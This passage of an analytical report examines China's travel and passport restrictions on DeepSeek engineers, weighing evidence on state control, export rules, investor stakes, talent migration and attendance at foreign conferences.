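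But Ren was turning down a favour, and Huawei wasn't defying any instruction by paying for its own research. Refusing a security request about staff would be riskier. The Manus case suggests that a firm in the position of DeepSeek, which was based in Hangzhou, would have little room to refuse. As Sun points out, Manus had built its product on American models, served users worldwide, taken American investment and moved its headquarters to Singapore. It depended on the Chinese state less than almost any comparable company, but the state still blocked its sale.

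The company's consent matters much less under the 2026 approval rule, because the 2012 exit-entry law lets officials stop an engineer at the border on security grounds, whatever the employer thinks. The best test of state control under the 2025 order would be how officials responded to a private AI firm that declined to collect passports or gave them back. None of the coverage describes such a case.

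### Control of movement and control of research

Travel restrictions alone do not show that the state controls DeepSeek's models, publications or strategy. A government can control where researchers travel without controlling what they work on, how much computing power they get or whether their results are published, or the reverse.

The state's power over the models comes from registration requirements. According to Sun, applicants must document where their training data came from and pass safety tests covering 31 listed risks, in a self-assessment of more than 100 pages. Companies had registered 748 services by the end of 2025. These rules affect what a DeepSeek chatbot may tell a user in Shanghai, whether or not the company's engineers have their passports.

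The state's power over publication became more direct on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported the details from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what the state classes as "core data". It also sets thresholds for large models, including more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a world top-ten ranking for capability. The rules would not cover access through apps and websites.

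The same account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. That was six days after the proposal and more than three weeks before public comments closed. If this is accurate, DeepSeek sought permission under rules that were still a draft, which is the behaviour Sun's theory predicts, and officials approved open release while restricting the travel of some of the people who build the models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about the claim.

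The evidence on who controls DeepSeek's strategy is mixed. Liang designed the company's first outside funding round, in June 2026, to keep control. The Standard reported that investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) found him still committed to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), a goal he had repeatedly stressed to investors the month before. But the state's AI investment fund invested directly in DeepSeek instead and kept its voting rights.

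Smith had listed direct state funding as a sign of deeper government involvement, along with board seats or special voting shares, privileged access to computing, and large government contracts. By mid-2026 DeepSeek had received direct state funding, and the fund's voting rights came close to another sign on the list. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that powerful state-backed institutions had joined the October round. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors in company records. These shareholdings are better evidence of state influence over strategy than the passport restrictions are, although voting rights fall far short of control.

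Officials also have more direct ways to influence strategy than refusing trips. In April 2026 the state planning agency and other bodies told AI firms, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, to reject American capital unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web. In September Gizmodo reported, according to a summary by InternetUA, that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over how they handled user queries involving Anthropic's model Claude. A regulator would have less need to investigate a company if the government already directed its daily work, though one agency may not know what another has approved.

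The Manus case is the best argument that control over travel can give the state control over a company's strategy. Its founders could not leave China while the authorities were undoing a business decision. Nobody has reported a similar bargain at DeepSeek. It would be strong evidence of one if the authorities approved a trip on condition that the company delay a model, drop a paper or accept an investor.

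### Comparisons with other restrictions

The closest precedent for the method is the long-standing practice of holding passports at Chinese state enterprises. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, noted that restricting citizens by profession is far less common. Unlike DeepSeek's staff, however, workers at state enterprises are employed by the state. Nuclear scientists are closer to DeepSeek's engineers in what they know, but many of those engineers joined a little-known start-up that published its work, and had no reason to expect travel limits.

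American deemed-export rules are a poor match for the travel approval rule. Under them, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that employee's country, and may need a licence. The rules restrict sharing information, so the employee can still fly home. China's 2026 outbound investment rules, quoted by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, are closer. They restrict sending technical staff abroad, or giving technical guidance across borders, in connection with prohibited exports. But both sets of rules depend on a particular technology, whereas the travel approval rule covers any trip a person takes, including a holiday.

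The United States also restricts what some private citizens may do with their skills. Since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence for certain work that supports advanced chipmaking in China, even if they have never held a security clearance. The American rule is comparable to the Chinese restrictions in the kind of people it affects, but it limits their work and leaves them free to travel.

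The rules for American security clearances come closest to prior approval. People with access to classified information must report private foreign travel in advance, and some need permission. The comparison works well for Chinese staff in posts that officially involve state secrets. It works less well for an engineer whom officials chose for general importance, because a clearance holder applied for the clearance and can give it up, and it doesn't work at all for spouses and children. An American who breaks the travel rules also keeps the passport, though they risk losing the clearance and the job.

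The Chinese approval rule therefore seems to differ in kind from the American ones when it covers private employees who never agreed to secrecy duties. Knowing the criteria for the list would settle whether it does. If everyone on the list had accepted a classified post, the rules would differ mostly in severity. Even then, the comparison would not show who runs DeepSeek, since engineers with clearances at the American arms maker Lockheed Martin also report their trips, and Lockheed is a private company.

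### A refused conference trip

Suppose a conference in Vancouver accepts a paper by a DeepSeek researcher, who asks to go and is told no.

If the state directs DeepSeek through its staff, officials should be the ones who refuse to let a researcher travel, and they should have some purpose beyond keeping the researcher in China. For example, they might offer to allow the trip once DeepSeek removes a section of a paper. Without such a condition, the refusal proves only that officials can keep the researcher in the country.

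If the purpose is to protect secrets, permission to travel should depend on what the researcher knows. Someone familiar with an unreleased model would have to stay, but a colleague who had worked only on published systems could present the paper instead. A refusal might come from DeepSeek alone, in which case it would not be evidence of state control.

If the company is anticipating officials' objections, a manager might refuse a trip because it could look bad, without consulting anyone. The refusal would prove only what the manager believed about the authorities. Researchers could check this by seeing whether the manager changes the answer after an official says the trip is fine.

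A refusal alone is consistent with all of these accounts. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know who made the decision, what reason they gave and what happened to the paper. If DeepSeek posted the paper online that week with the methods intact, the refusal restricted only the researcher's travel and not the release of the research.

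## Do the restrictions keep people and knowledge in China?

Refusing a researcher's trip keeps them in China but may not keep their knowledge there, because much of what DeepSeek's engineers know is already online. Restrictions on current staff could also persuade younger engineers to leave sooner.

### What the restrictions can prevent

The restrictions most clearly make it harder for foreign firms to recruit. A laboratory in California can interview a DeepSeek engineer by video, but the engineer can't take the job without a passport or, under the 2026 rule, without official approval. American employers depend heavily on Chinese talent. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a study by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, which found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. But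 many of them moved as graduate students and found American jobs afterwards, which the approval rule still allows.

The restrictions also reduce the risk of detention, since no foreign government can arrest someone who stays in Hangzhou. Fear of detention has some basis beyond Meng's case. American prosecutors brought a series of high-profile indictments against Chinese researchers in the United States, many of which collapsed, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Those cases involved people working in the United States, so the risk to an engineer visiting for a week is probably much smaller.

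Whether the restrictions prevent leaks depends on what might leak. An engineer could reveal the size of an unreleased model in one conversation, but teaching a rival how to train that model would take much longer.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on by working together and that papers do not convey. DeepSeek's own research shows the difference between this skill and published knowledge. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a model to handle long texts without comparing every word with every earlier one. The model reads compressed summaries of earlier blocks, picks the most relevant blocks to read in full, and always reads the most recent text. The paper gives the formulas and describes a test on a 27-billion-parameter model.

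An engineer anywhere can read a published paper and try to rebuild the method. The people who built it also know things that are hard to write down, such as which odd patterns in a training run are harmless and which mean the run should be stopped. A new colleague learns this over months of watching them deal with problems.

Travel limits do nothing to contain DeepSeek's published models and papers, which are available abroad as soon as the company uploads them. The limits can keep tacit knowledge in China, but mainly by stopping people from taking jobs abroad. A week at a conference is too short to pass on much skill, though it might lead to a job offer.

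Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, said in an interview that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". ChinaTechNews excerpted the interview in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an article that covered visa restrictions and export controls as well as travel scrutiny. Li expected elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers moved less. China's approval rule, by contrast, applies to the people officials consider most important.

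Keeping engineers at home also limits what they can learn from foreigners. A DeepSeek researcher who never works alongside people from Google or a Canadian university can still read their papers, but misses the same kind of unwritten knowledge that Beijing wants to protect.

### How the restrictions could backfire

Bloomberg warned in a May 2026 story carried by ThePrint that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. A recent graduate unknown to officials can go abroad to study, but after a breakthrough at DeepSeek may need permission even for a personal trip. Engineers who foresee this have a reason to leave before they become valuable.

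A good job in Beijing is less attractive to Chinese researchers already abroad if taking it could mean giving up the freedom to leave again. The Manus bans might also lead new founders to start in Singapore and hire there from the beginning.

Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argued that limits on skilled workers would do more damage than China's tighter controls on money leaving the country. She told the German broadcaster DW that companies "cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane" (quoted in Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*). Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, warned that the controls could erode confidence and speed up capital flight. Both were predicting effects on the wider economy, and neither gave figures on AI researchers.

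DeepSeek has been expanding quickly, although Bloomberg also expected the restrictions to make recruitment harder. In May 2026 it hired a former engineer from the American trading firm Jane Street (Chow 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*). In June, a month after the approval rule became public, the company said it wanted to at least double the size of every department (Hale 2026, *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI*). About 150 more openings followed in September.

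DeepSeek's job advertisements are weak evidence that the restrictions do no harm, because they don't show how many good candidates turned the company down. All of the September posts were for engineers and none for researchers, according to Tao (2026), *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*. Researchers would probably miss going to conferences the most.

### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

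The most detailed data on DeepSeek's staff come from two studies of the people credited on its papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 contributors to five papers released between January 2024 and early 2025. Zegart and Johnston found past employers or universities for 201 of them in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for only one year.

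In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, Johnston and Zegart extended the work to seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271, or 53.5 percent. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States also returned.

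These figures can't show that the restrictions work. The researchers collected the first set of data in February 2025, before The Information reported that DeepSeek was limiting travel, and most of the authors were already in China. The 70.3 percent is also not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general, because someone who went to America and stayed would be unlikely to write a DeepSeek paper. The sample therefore leaves out most of the people China has lost.

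Some of the individual careers in the first study also look doubtful. It lists Wang Bingxuan, who contributed to all five papers, as having stayed in the United States. It shows Liang, who studied in Zhejiang and ran a hedge fund there, moving repeatedly between China and America. It also links DeepSeek authors to a children's hospital in Boston. The catalogue has probably merged some authors' records with those of other people with the same name. Such errors would tend to add false foreign experience, so the true share of authors with purely Chinese careers may be higher than the studies found.

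### Chinese researchers in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang followed people whom the Hoover studies mostly leave out. They started with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and selected the 100 who had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

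This supports part of the backfire argument. If a travel rule does push a young engineer to leave for an American doctorate, China will probably lose that person for a long time. But the few who return can matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded the DeepSeek rival Moonshot AI in 2023.

There is no good evidence yet that engineers are leaving earlier. Before the restrictions, Chinese researchers were increasingly staying in China. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28 percent in 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang inferred, from limited data, that more of China's talented researchers were choosing not to go to America at all.

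*The returnees* (Liu, 2026) also described a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. A Financial Times commentary that CNA republished as *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) attributed the change among entrepreneurs to better opportunities in China. Liu's article appeared eight days after Bloomberg revealed the approval rule, too soon to show any effect on decisions to return.

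The United States still attracts far more AI researchers from China than China attracts from the United States. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). That ratio reflects many years of migration, so it would barely change even if the new rules had a large effect. The choices of students finishing their degrees in 2026 and 2027 would be a better early sign.

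### Leaving for Chinese rivals

Exit controls do not cover moves to other Chinese companies, and several DeepSeek researchers have made one. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody at DeepSeek is starting a company"), named four:

| Researcher | New employer | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Xiaomi | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | Tencent | Late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | DeepRoute, a self-driving company | January 2026 |
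| Guo Daya | ByteDance | April 2026 |

All four were among the 31 people whom Zegart and Johnston identified as contributors to all of DeepSeek's first five papers. DeepSeek therefore lost at least an eighth of that group to other Chinese companies in about six months, after it reportedly took some employees' passports. Guo was also one of 18 "core contributors" to R1.

None of the four went abroad, but that may not be because of the restrictions, since AI specialists at other Chinese companies also tend to move within the country. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 people left ByteDance's main model team in a year and about 30 of them joined Tencent. Top specialists could earn 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year, so they did not need to emigrate to be well paid. The count relies on Chinese media and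 recruiters, who may have missed people who went overseas.

冯 reported that departures from DeepSeek became rare after it began raising outside money. The approval rule, which became public at around the same time, can't explain the change because it does not stop anyone from joining Tencent. Stock options are a better explanation. DeepSeek gave them to important and long-serving staff, and investors valued the company, which had only a few hundred employees, at more than 500 billion yuan. Liang had also told investors that keeping the team stable was a core interest he would not compromise on, which discouraged them from poaching staff.

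A researcher's move from DeepSeek to ByteDance is a loss for DeepSeek, but from the state's perspective it keeps the knowledge in China and may help another Chinese company catch up.

### DeepSeek at conferences abroad

In July 2025, four months after the passport story, *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) won a best paper award at ACL 2025, a major language technology conference held in Vienna. The conference's online listing for the paper includes a poster on 29 July. The award does not show that DeepSeek's employees could travel.

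Eleven of the paper's 15 authors, including Liang, listed only DeepSeek as their affiliation. Two were at Peking University and one at the University of Washington. The first author, Yuan Jingyang, listed both DeepSeek and Peking University and gave a university e-mail address, which suggests a student working with the company more than a permanent employee.

Yuan presented the work at the conference, according to *DeepSeek's Next-Gen Tech Leaked Early; Liang Wenfeng Wins ACL2025 Best Paper Award*, an online article of uncertain origin. If so, someone affiliated with DeepSeek probably appeared abroad after March 2025. But a student whose passport High-Flyer never held could have made the trip without the company relaxing its restrictions. The article does not mention any of the 11 authors affiliated only with DeepSeek travelling to Vienna.

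None of the coverage of the 2026 controls establishes whether DeepSeek employees attended that year's main conferences. Author lists don't show who attended, since one co-author can present for everyone. A dated talk or photograph that places a full-time employee abroad would be better evidence.

### American barriers to the same trips

A DeepSeek engineer who misses a conference in San Diego may have had permission from Beijing but no American visa. Sheehan and Zhuang traced new obstacles for Chinese researchers, including student visa restrictions and long renewal delays, back to 2018. Some researchers told them that customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of friends or colleagues. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. MIT Technology Review (2024) cited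 reports of border officers questioning Chinese graduate students or turning them away.

In December 2025, daily flights between China and the United States were still below 30 percent of their pre-pandemic level. The Straits Times reported that the Trump administration has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. Most of these barriers predate the restrictions at DeepSeek, and they help Beijing keep its engineers at home.

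Attendance at conferences outside the United States could help separate the effect of Chinese travel limits from that of American visa refusals. An American visa refusal doesn't prevent travel to Vienna, for example, so a fall in attendance there by DeepSeek staff would point more clearly to Chinese limits. Researchers could also compare DeepSeek employees with their university co-authors, who face similar visa problems but whose passports DeepSeek does not hold. This comparison would be imperfect because China also restricts some academics. Nobody has published such a study.

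### International AI safety meetings

The coverage of the restrictions does not describe any Chinese developer missing an international AI safety meeting because of them. Liang's absence from Paris comes closest, but no outlet reported that officials ordered him not to go.

The restrictions could still reduce these exchanges in ways that are hard to see. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed, takes tacit skill, like other AI research. Engineers learn this skill faster by running tests together than by reading each other's reports. Officials have more reason to approve a place on a government delegation than a week of informal work at a laboratory in London.

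The duty to report foreign contacts, which the Journal described in 2025, may also make people more guarded when they do travel. An engineer who must tell the authorities whom they met is less likely to admit to a foreign colleague that a safety test at their company went badly.
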